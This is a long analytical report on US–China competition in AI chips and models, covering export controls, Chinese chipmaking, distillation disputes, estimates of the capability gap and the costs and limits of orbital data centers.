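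TrendForce, a market research firm in Taiwan, expects Chinese companies to win nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip sales in 2026, up from 45% in 2025. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of China's AI computing power in 2027. Both forecasts can be right because the first measures chip sales and the second measures computing power.

The largest difference is rented chips. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia gains computing power but buys no chip in China. The institute expects rentals to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, out of a total of 8.8 million, ServerNews reports. If all the rented chips are American designs, the totals divide as follows:

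| Where the computing power comes from | Million H100-equivalents in 2027 |
|---|---|
| American-designed chips rented abroad | 2.8 |
| American-designed chips in China | 2.9 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 3.1 |
| Total | 8.8 |

Chinese designs already provide about half of the total if rentals are excluded. If the November rule on remote access kept rentals at about 1 million, the American share of the total including rentals would fall to 56%.

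Companies bought or smuggled most of China's American chips into the country before 2026. Those chips still run, but they don't count as 2026 sales. Foreign companies sold more than half of the roughly 4 million AI chips that China bought in 2025, so Chinese companies would have to make most of the sales for several years to replace the foreign chips.

Counting chips also makes the Chinese share look larger than measuring computing power would. Huawei's 2026 chips average about 0.6 H100-equivalents each. If a company installed nine of them and one smuggled B300, Chinese designs would make up 90% of its chips but only 68% of its computing power.

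Finally, Chinese chipmakers' share can rise because the market shrinks. TrendForce expects their shipments to grow by more than 83% in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. They shipped about 1.64 million AI chips in 2025, so they would ship about 3 million in 2026. If that were 90% of the market, the market would total about 3.3 million chips, down from 4 million. TrendForce may also leave out the million or more Nvidia graphics cards that Chinese companies bought in 2026, since those are not high-end AI chips. The bank UBS expects Chinese chipmakers' share to reach nearly 90% only in 2028.

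### Whether controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

American controls on finished chips have helped Chinese chipmakers find customers. In 2023 SMIC used only 75% of its capacity on average, and its profits fell by more than 60%. By the second quarter of 2026 it was using 93.7% and raising prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces processors as advanced as Huawei's, so Chinese designers cut off from TSMC have little choice but to use it. The Chinese chip designer Cambricon doubled its revenue in the first half of 2026.

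Huawei also says the controls forced it to build a supply chain inside China, as Xu explained in remarks reported by Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Such statements are partly advertising, but Huawei had been content to use TSMC until Washington stopped it.

SMIC's boom is weaker evidence that China can make enough advanced chips than it looks. The company's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said the growth came mostly from parts such as power-management chips, not from AI processors. Many of those parts go into AI data centers, but they don't need SMIC's most advanced process. Beijing's subsidies and its pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips also contributed to the growth.

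Controls on machines and memory have held back China's chipmaking. Without EUV, SMIC can't match TSMC's density, and without foreign HBM, Huawei can't finish as many chips as SMIC could supply. Feith argues that loosening the controls would subsidize China's chip industry. This is convincing for chipmaking machines, which would let SMIC produce more and better chips, but less so for finished Nvidia chips, which compete with Huawei's. Huawei can currently sell everything it makes, however.

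Without the controls, Huawei would probably still order its processors from TSMC, made on the same processes as Nvidia's. It would have much better chips, and SMIC would have less AI business and less money to improve. The controls have therefore left China with fewer and worse AI chips this decade, while encouraging it to build more of the industry at home. That industry will be worth much more if it solves its problems with lithography and memory.

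### Signs of a breakthrough

A Chinese EUV machine would change the outlook most, but Epoch AI doesn't expect one to be in use before 2030. A prototype would matter less than commercial chip production on such a machine, because ASML took many years to get from one to the other. In November 2026 Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment displayed a new lithography platform, but it is a "dry" machine, a less advanced type than the deep ultraviolet machines SMIC already uses for its best chips. Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* quotes an industry observer who thinks the gap with the frontier "is no longer wide".

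Memory supply could improve sooner. The clearest sign would be CXMT's HBM yield rising from a fifth to more than half. Another would be large sales of the 144-gigabyte version of the 950DT, which probably needs 12-layer stacks. Epoch AI thinks CXMT can currently mass-produce only eight-layer stacks. If Huawei can ship the 960DT in large numbers in 2027, it must have found much more memory, either from CXMT or from smugglers. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that analysts expect Huawei's systems to fill part of the gap left by the loss of rented chips by 2027.

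Outsiders can't see SMIC's yields, but they can get indirect evidence by taking its chips apart. If Huawei went back to dies of 600 square millimeters or more and a teardown showed that SMIC had made them, that would probably mean SMIC's chips had far fewer defects than they do now. Falling prices for Ascend chips would also suggest fewer defects.

Huawei also has a plan that doesn't depend on EUV. It wants to stack one layer of processor circuits on another, a method it calls LogicFolding, and has started with phone chips. The first one fits 54% more transistors into the same area. China can buy most of the machines for joining the two layers because American controls don't cover them. The Dutch company Besi, which makes some of these machines, got 45% of its sales from China in late 2025, up from 27% earlier that year.

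AI chips are much harder to stack because they are larger and hotter. At the fault rate in the earlier example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but fewer than 2% of stacks of 800-square-millimeter dies would. Both figures would be higher if Huawei tested the dies first and joined only good ones. Huawei doesn't plan a stacked Ascend chip until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its processors in 2028, on a TSMC process that is already about twice as dense as SMIC's.

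## Whether a lead in chips becomes a lead in AI

Most of the policies in this contest assume that the country with more chips will have better AI, but so far a large lead in chips has produced only a modest lead in models. The top American AI companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, yet the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours. Either extra computing power helps less than it seems to, or Chinese companies have found ways to make up for having less of it.

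### What 16 times the computing power is worth

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes how the Institute for Progress has tried to account for the difference. Each step up in a model's ability takes several times more computing power than the last, so the lead depends on how many times the weaker side would have to double its computing power to catch up. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings. Based on how abilities have grown with computing power in the past, the institute estimates that this should put American companies about 13 months ahead, or three and a quarter months per doubling. It estimates that distillation reduces that lead by six and a half months, or two doublings, which helps Chinese companies about as much as having four times as many chips.

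This calculation depends heavily on the ratio of 16, and nobody knows exactly how much computing power each company has. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind alone could have had from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An error that large in the American total would change the expected lead by more than four months. The table applies the institute's rate to other ratios and uses six and a half months as the actual gap. The ratio of seven is Epoch AI's estimate for the two countries as a whole.

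| American advantage in computing power | Expected lead (months) | Months that Chinese companies must have made up in other ways |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| 16 times | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| 32 times | 16.3 | 9.8 |

The institute's numbers also leave distillation as the only explanation for how Chinese companies narrow the gap, because subtracting its six and a half months from the 13 months attributed to the American lead in chips gives exactly the gap that outsiders observe. If Chinese companies also gain from published research, then distillation must save them less time, or the lead in chips must give American companies more. ChinaTalk suspects that following the leader saves somewhat more than six and a half months in total. It also thinks the true gap is about two months longer than release dates suggest, since American companies often use their best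 models internally for months before releasing them.

### Other ways to catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could keep up. A new method narrows the gap only if it helps that company more than its rivals.

Chinese companies invent good methods, and a shortage of chips gives them a reason to look for methods that use computing power efficiently. A well-known example is DeepSeek's way of reducing the memory a model needs. Brookings regards such innovations as real and distillation as only part of the explanation for Chinese companies' progress. But DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can use them too. Finding new methods also requires experiments, which need chips. American companies can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared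 with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Copying other people's research is quicker than doing it. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies produced their own within months, some with several times less computing power. But a company that learns a method on the day of a rival's release may still need three months to train a model with it, and the rival keeps improving in the meantime. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from doing their own research.

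Waiting also lowers the price of training material. AI companies buy specialized data and practice tasks that software can grade automatically, and ChinaTalk notes that suppliers often sell the same material to others for much less a few months later. This favors followers, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Epoch AI finds distillation the most convincing explanation it considers, and guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it. That fits the institute's factor of four. But both estimates rely partly on the same experiments by DeepSeek, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

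### How distillation works

Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text and then improve it by reinforcement learning. They give it a problem, let it try many solutions, and adjust its parameters to favor whatever worked. Most attempts fail, so this takes a lot of computing power. American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

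A company that distills skips much of this trial and error. It sends problems to a finished American model, records the answers (and the reasoning, if it can), and trains its own model to imitate them. According to the same article, DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from its most powerful model to raise a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Distillation has limits. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A version distilled into a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. To build a model that does well on long and varied tasks, a developer probably still needs to do a lot of its own reinforcement learning.

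### Anthropic's accusations and the Chinese denials

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, of distilling Claude. Toner (2026) told the Senate that the three had allegedly used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns. All three American companies called this a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual matter rather than a crime.

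Anthropic's later figures were much larger. In September it said five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million exchanges, many of them about software engineering. In an April memorandum, the White House had already accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling on an industrial scale (CNAS, 2026).

Moonshot has been accused of distilling American models and training on restricted chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded", according to Heffernan. Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. A commentary from Fudan University describes the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, prompted by American unease about China's open models.

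Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter, and outsiders can't inspect its records. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but that is weak evidence of distillation, because the web is full of text that Claude and ChatGPT wrote. The best evidence that distillation is common comes from China. In July 2026 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told his staff not to distill other companies' models and acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that he thought copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to overtake American companies.

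It is harder to say how much the campaigns helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that companies often use a strong model for routine work such as cleaning data, and says the campaigns in Anthropic's first report probably had very mixed effects. Interconnected, a technology blog, argues that startups distill because they lack good data, while big companies can use data from their other businesses. Anthropic's later accusation against Alibaba, one of China's biggest technology companies, counts against that explanation.

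American companies have since made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect suspicious requests. Anthropic says this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around it. Coding will be the hardest to protect because programmers have to see the code Claude writes and most of the actions it takes. A Chinese developer can run that code and train on whatever works.

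### Why estimates of the gap differ

Epoch AI's general measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines the results of many tests. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's ability C, the test's difficulty D, and a number s for how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the known scores, which lets it compare models that took different tests. It can then look up when the best American model had the ability that the best Chinese model has now. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

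The measured gap between Chinese and US models can vary a lot with the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), measured it in two ways when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index. Artificial Analysis gave 58% of the weight to agent tasks and fairly short coding problems, where Kimi K3 was strong. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

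These figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Kimi K3. Policymakers may care more about how long China will take to match today's best American model. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 11 months after its release in April 2026. The two gaps differ whenever one side's progress speeds up.

Other analysts compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at an average of four months between January and May 2026. In September Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, estimated it at three to six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

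The gap seems to have grown since then. In late November, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware. Part of the difference comes from tests added to the index, on which Chinese models do slightly worse. Rankings also change quickly. Kimi K3 fell from third place to ninth within about two months of its release, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026).

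Public tests probably make Chinese models look better than they are. An earlier analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can practice for a public test, or train on its questions by accident.

In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers. A lead of that size means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. The lead can also be expressed as 2.7%, but that percentage means little because Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero.

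*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found leading Chinese open models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, a gap similar to the general one. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. According to The Decoder, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a Claude model from February on 70 tasks such as finding software flaws. A joint American and British assessment later found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest American models. In October Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months.

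| Comparison | Date | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese and American models | Since 2023 | 7 on average |
| Epoch AI, open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 on average |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | July 2026 | 1.5 |
| scaling01, Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| AISI, cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, open and closed models | September 2026 | 3 to 6 |
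| Epoch AI, cyber tasks | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

Nearly all of these estimates put China less than eight months behind. A gap of four to seven months is a reasonable summary for public models in 2026. The true gap is somewhat longer if American companies have much better unreleased models.

### What a month of delay means

The November 2026 rule on remote access should reduce China's computing power, and ChinaTalk has modeled the effect in months of compute delay. If Chinese companies would reach a certain amount of computing power in March without the rule but in June with it, the delay is three months. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because training the most advanced models takes large clusters.

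ChinaTalk estimates that each further tenth of the rented chips that the rule cuts off would add a little over a month to China's delay by the end of 2028. Simple arithmetic supports this figure. Rented chips provide about a third of China's computing power in large clusters, so cutting off a tenth of them removes about 3.3% of the total. If that total grew by 50% a year, or 3.4% a month, China would make up the loss in about a month. If it doubled every year, China would need only two and a half weeks.

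The rule's effectiveness is the largest unknown, and it explains about half of the spread in ChinaTalk's results. Its effectiveness depends on which leases the rule covers, how many licenses BIS grants, and how many chips Chinese companies can still reach through intermediaries.

Chinese models would probably fall behind by much less than China's computing power. If the rule stopped half of the rented chips, China's computing power would be set back five or six months, according to ChinaTalk's model. China would lose about a sixth of its computing power in large clusters. If its top companies lost the same share, the American advantage in computing power would rise from 16 times to about 19 times. At the Institute for Progress's rate of three and a quarter months per doubling, that would add less than a month to the gap between models. The delay for models is shorter because they also improve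 through better methods, which Chinese companies would still have. Those companies could also still distill American models or steal their parameters.

That calculation may understate the harm to particular companies. A developer that loses its lease partway through a training run could lose months. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has fewer advanced chips. Computing power may also become more valuable as AI models do more of the research, and Epoch AI expects this effect to matter within a few years.

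Tom's Hardware reports that the gap could widen to about nine months. If it does, it will be hard to tell whether the rule on rented chips was the cause, because American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation shortly before the rule took effect.

### Whether controls pushed China toward open models

American controls may also have changed the kind of AI Chinese companies develop. A company that is short of chips can publish its model and let other people run and improve it on their own hardware. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that this openness helps China innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

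To look for a link with American policy, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, copied AI projects into their own accounts in the weeks around four events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and the tighter rules of December 2024. Copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week (about one extra copy every seven weeks) among developers they associated with China, and by 0.012 (about one every year and a half) among those they associated with the United States. The difference was largest around the export controls, which supports the idea that the controls mattered.

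But Jin and colleagues assigned each copy to a country by the hour of the day rather than by the developer's location, counting hours 0 to 17 as Chinese and the rest as American. If those hours are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" group covers 18 hours of the day, including the whole European working day and the morning in New York. A rise in European interest would then be counted as Chinese.

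Even if the locations were perfectly accurate, the timing wouldn't prove that controls caused the copying, because other things happened in the same weeks. DeepSeek, for example, released its V3 model on December 26, 2024, less than four weeks after the last of the four events. China was also promoting open-source software long before the chip controls, and startups have commercial reasons to publish models that customers might not pay for.

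Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers wrote more papers on efficient AI after 2022, relative to American researchers. This is consistent with the controls having had an effect, but the comparison uses the number of papers, not their share of each country's research. China's total output of AI papers was growing quickly, so papers on efficiency could have increased without any change in priorities. The study therefore shows that China's turn toward open and efficient models coincided with tighter controls, but not how much the controls contributed.

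### The best model and the most used

A country can have the best model without having the most users. Alibaba's Qwen models passed a billion downloads by March 2026, and about 70% of new models built from existing ones used Qwen, according to Technically, a technology newsletter. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) describes Chinese models as offering about 90% of the capabilities of American ones at a lower price. That is probably enough for simple tasks such as sorting customer emails.

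Download counts are a poor measure of how much work a model does. Chinese open models also handle most of the text that passes through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, but Epoch AI warns that most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. Despite their models' popularity, the six leading Chinese developers together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

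A free model still needs chips to run on. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each it takes 35 H100s just to hold it in memory. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) notes that users have to run it in the cloud on advanced chips, nearly all of them American designs. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for it, more than some American models cost. DeepSeek's V4 is cheaper, but CFR argues that a low price matters little if DeepSeek lacks the chips to serve many customers.

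Publishing a model's parameters helps a Chinese developer get around its shortage of chips, because a company in Texas or Brazil can then run the model on its own hardware. The developer gains influence and can use the improvements other people make, but it gives up much of the revenue it could use to buy chips. As a Chinese open model becomes more successful abroad, its users are also likely to need more American chips.

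Computing power matters most when AI does large amounts of work. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to employees whose number depends on a country's supply of chips. If two countries had equally good models but one had ten times the computing power, it could run ten times as many of these AI workers. If the other country's models needed half as much computing power per task, that country would still have only a fifth as many. Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares chips to production lines, since a factory with few of them can still make an excellent product but can't make enough for everyone.

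## Whether orbital computing can matter by the early 2030s

American companies may soon have more AI chips than they can find electricity for, which is the best argument for putting some in orbit. Orbital computing is physically possible, and if launches of SpaceX's Starship rocket become cheap and routine, satellites could add as much as a few gigawatts of computing a year by the early 2030s, mostly for inference. Training the largest models across thousands of satellites is much harder. China would gain little from orbital computing because it is short of chips and has plenty of electricity.

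### Power and heat

A one-gigawatt data center in orbit could consist of 10,000 satellites that each supply 100 kilowatts to their chips. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (van Berkel, 2026) assumes that the satellites' solar panels convert 30% of sunlight into electricity, which gives about 400 watts per square meter in a near-constantly sunlit orbit. Each satellite then needs 250 square meters of panels, and the whole system needs 2.5 square kilometers.

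Nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat. A satellite has no air or water to carry it away, so it must radiate it into space as infrared light. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the area this takes:

P = A × σ × T⁴

P is the heat in watts, A is the radiating surface in square meters, T is its temperature in kelvin, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 370 kelvin (97°C), which Musk says chips can tolerate, each square meter radiates about 1,063 watts. A 100-kilowatt satellite therefore needs 100,000 ÷ 1,063, or about 94 square meters of radiating surface. A flat panel radiates from both sides, so a panel of about 47 square meters is enough.

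Real hardware needs more area. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, assumes a radiator at 350 kelvin and allows for imperfect surfaces, heat absorbed from the sun and the Earth, and the satellite's other equipment. It calculates that every 100 kilowatts of computing needs 250 square meters of radiator. The solar panels must also be larger, at 564 square meters, partly because they wear out. Running the radiator 10% hotter would cut its area by almost a third, if the chips could tolerate the heat.

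Cooling is therefore a smaller obstacle than many people assume. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, puts cooling at 2% to 5% of the total cost. But that estimate assumes radiators at least 13 times lighter than those on the International Space Station for the same amount of heat, and nobody has deployed such radiators at this size.

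### Weight and launch prices

Musk has spoken of satellites that provide 100 kilowatts per tonne. At that ratio, one gigawatt of satellites would weigh 10,000 tonnes. Van Berkel multiplies this by an expected Starship price of $200 per kilogram and gets a launch cost of $2 billion, which is modest next to the $35 billion to $60 billion cost of a ground site.

Both assumptions are optimistic. SpaceX's Starlink V3 internet satellite weighs about 20 kilograms per kilowatt of solar power, and it doesn't have to carry and cool a rack of AI chips. Turyshev's estimate for an orbital data center is 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the study behind Google's Project Suncatcher, puts the launch price at $3,600 per kilogram on SpaceX's Falcon 9. Forethought uses about $1,500.

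| Weight per kilowatt | Weight of one gigawatt | Launch at $200 per kg | Launch at $1,500 per kg | Launch at $3,600 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk) | 10,000 tonnes | $2 billion | $15 billion | $36 billion |
| 20 kg (Starlink V3) | 20,000 tonnes | $4 billion | $30 billion | $72 billion |
| 40 kg (within Turyshev's range) | 40,000 tonnes | $8 billion | $60 billion | $144 billion |

The computer is a small part of the weight. Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy weighs about half a tonne, so a 175-kilowatt satellite that carried one would have about 3 kilograms of computer per kilowatt. To meet Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt, SpaceX would have to fit the panels, radiators, engines and frame into the remaining 7 kilograms per kilowatt.

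The Google study bases its $200 price on SpaceX's record, in which the price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass launched. If that continued, the price would reach $200 around 2035, after about 1,800 Starship flights carrying 370,000 tonnes. At 20 kilograms per kilowatt, 18 gigawatts of satellites would weigh that much, so builders of orbital data centers might have to pay for many expensive launches before prices fell. Starlink could account for much of the launched mass instead. SpaceX plans about 100,000 of its newest internet satellites, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026), and at two tonnes each they would weigh 200,000 tonnes.

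Launch costs could also fall faster than that. Forethought calculates that if each stage of Starship flew ten times, a launch would cost SpaceX about $93 per kilogram. SpaceX would pay only that to launch its own satellites, but Google and other customers would pay whatever SpaceX charged.

### Why the cost estimates differ

Wood Mackenzie's *Orbital Data Centres Cost Three Times More Than Terrestrial Alternatives* estimates that one gigawatt in orbit would cost $170 billion, more than three times as much as on the ground. Satellites and launches make up about 60% of that, or $102 billion, compared with van Berkel's $2 billion.

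Most of the difference comes from what each estimate covers. Van Berkel assumes a future launch price and a very light satellite, and leaves out the cost of building the satellites. Wood Mackenzie includes construction and uses present-day costs. Its announcement gives no launch price or satellite weight, but other figures show how the total could reach $102 billion. At 20 kilograms per kilowatt and $3,600 per kilogram, launches would cost $72 billion, leaving $30 billion for satellites at $1,500 per kilogram.

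Wood Mackenzie says orbital costs must fall by 70% to match those on the ground, and that this depends on launch costs continuing to fall. By its own numbers, cheaper launches would not be enough. Even if satellites and launches were free, the remaining $68 billion in orbital costs would exceed the cost of an entire ground site, which is less than $57 billion.

Turyshev proposes a simpler test. Orbital and ground data centers both need chips, so a satellite only has to be cheaper than the building, power equipment and cooling it replaces. Epoch AI's $44 billion ground site includes about $14 billion for these, or $14,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the satellites could cost at most $350 per kilogram to build and launch. A launch price of $200 per kilogram would leave $150 to build the satellite, including its solar cells, lasers and engines. If engineers halved the weight,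 that would rise to $500, so lighter satellites matter as much as cheaper rockets. Free sunlight would also save about $3 billion in electricity over five years, but the ground building will last much longer than that.

Other analysts also find that orbit costs about three times as much today. TechTarget reports on a public cost model by Andrew McCalip of Varda Space Industries, though the model seems to leave out the chips. The consultancy BCG expects the extra cost to shrink over the next decade but not disappear, while Forethought is more optimistic.

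| Estimate for one gigawatt | Orbit | Ground | Orbit as a multiple of ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood Mackenzie, today | $170 billion | Under $57 billion | More than 3 |
| McCalip, over five years | $51.1 billion | $15.9 billion | 3.2 |
| BCG, today | Not given | Not given | 2.5 to 3 |
| BCG, over the next decade | Not given | Not given | About 1.5 |
| Forethought, five years, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $37.6 billion | 1.3 |
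| Forethought, five years, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | $37.6 billion | 0.9 |

Forethought's ratios of orbital to ground cost look low partly because both totals include $25.6 billion of computing hardware. Excluding that hardware, computing in orbit would cost nearly twice as much as on the ground at a launch price of $250 per kilogram.

Orbital data centers could be worth a higher price if they came online sooner. Patrick Bowen, who runs the chip startup Neurophos, told TechTarget that SpaceX doesn't need to be cheaper: "It just needs to be faster." A gigawatt's worth of chips costs about $30 billion and stays useful for about five years, so each year of waiting for power wastes about $6 billion. In Forethought's model, orbit costs $10.6 billion more than a grid-connected site at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, which would be worth paying to avoid a delay of about two years.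 Wood Mackenzie puts the extra cost at more than $110 billion, which no plausible delay would justify.

But a ground site with its own solar panels and gas turbines would also avoid the wait for a grid connection, and Forethought estimates that it would cost $36.8 billion over five years, less than an orbital site at a launch price of $250 per kilogram. The argument that orbit is faster is therefore strongest if turbines remain scarce.

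### Why training is harder than inference

In a large training run, each rack of chips can hold a copy of the model and work on different examples. After every step, the racks must average their corrections, which sends a lot of data across the network. Engineers compare networks by imagining each one cut in half and adding up the speed of the links that cross the cut. Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks on the ground with 8,000 satellites this way, treating one satellite as equal to one rack.

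On the ground, each rack has 72 links, each running at 100 gigabytes per second, and switches let half of them carry data across the cut at once. Satellites have no cables between them, so van Berkel's design uses lasers to link each one to its nearest neighbors at Starlink's current 12.5 gigabytes per second. The satellites form either a flat grid or a cube, with opposite sides also linked, so every row crosses the cut twice. With N satellites, 2 × N^(1/2) links cross the cut in the flat grid and 2 × N^(2/3) in the cube.

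| Network | Links across the cut | Total speed (terabytes per second) | Ground speed as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | ½ × 8,000 × 72 = 288,000 | 28,800 | 1 |
| Flat grid of satellites | 2 × 8,000^(1/2) = 179 | 2.2 | 12,880 |
| Cube of satellites | 2 × 8,000^(2/3) = 800 | 10 | 2,880 |

Training would slow down by less than these multiples, because the ground network has capacity to spare. Van Berkel estimates that training a model with a trillion parameters takes about 500,000 operations for every byte that crosses the cut. At 10 trillion bytes per second, the cube could therefore do at most 5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The ground site does about 2 × 10²¹, or 400 times as many. Putting more chips on each satellite would make the problem worse. With eight times as many, 1,000 satellites would be enough, but only 200 links would cross the cut.

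Faster laser links would help a great deal. The Google study argues that ordinary data-center equipment could carry 10 terabits per second between satellites, 100 times Starlink's speed, if the satellites flew close together. A laser beam spreads out, so a satellite half as far away receives four times the power. Google's researchers have sent 800 gigabits per second each way over a short path in the laboratory. They also simulated a cluster of 81 satellites within one kilometer of its center, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart.

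With links that fast, the cube would be only about four times slower than the ground site, according to van Berkel's formula. But in such a network, averaging the corrections sends data across the cut several times, and tens of thousands of laser beams would have to stay on target. Van Berkel calls even ten years optimistic for training leading models in orbit at a competitive cost. That judgment is convincing for the early 2030s, since Google's largest simulated cluster has only 81 satellites.

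Inference avoids most of this because each satellite can answer requests by itself. Kimi K3 needs the memory of 35 H100s, so a satellite with 72 of Nvidia's Rubin chips could hold the whole model. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a satellite designed for inference, with half-meter copper links instead of lasers between satellites.

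NSDPI (2026), a policy institute at the University of Virginia, instead considers training one of the best early uses, because companies can schedule it in batches. Batch scheduling helps when contact with the ground is intermittent, but it does not improve the links between satellites. The institute's view may hold for models small enough to train on one satellite.

The link to the ground limits some kinds of inference too. On Turyshev's assumptions, a satellite with a laser that can send 200 gigabits per second would average about 26, because clouds often block the beam or the satellite is out of sight of its ground stations. That is plenty for text but could be too little for services that move a lot of video or large files.

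### Radiation, repairs and re-entry

Radiation wears chips out and also causes sudden errors. Google tested one of its AI chips in a proton beam. It expected a satellite with 10 millimeters of aluminum shielding to receive 750 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) over five years. The chip's memory became unreliable at 2,000 rad, but radiation damage caused no permanent failure up to 15,000. Turyshev cites about 5,000 rad over five years in a similar orbit behind 3.5 millimeters of aluminum. That is well above the level at which the memory became unreliable, so satellites may need thicker shielding, which would make them heavier.

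The same test implied about nine undetected errors per chip per year. For a chatbot, that is roughly one faulty answer in three million. In training, though, one chip's mistake can spread to the others. If 8,000 satellites carried 72 such chips each, the fleet would have an undetected error about every six seconds. The Google study says the effect on training needs more research.

Technicians can replace a failed chip on the ground but not in orbit. Forethought assumes that an orbital data center loses 9% of its computing power a year, which would leave it with 62% after five years unless the owner launched replacements. Turyshev calculates that a 10% yearly risk of losing each satellite raises the cost of delivered computing by 27% over five years, and a 20% risk by 58%.

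Satellites in low orbit last about five years. AI chips go out of date about as quickly, which makes replacing the satellites less wasteful, but to maintain a million of them, SpaceX would have to replace 200,000 a year, or about 550 a day.

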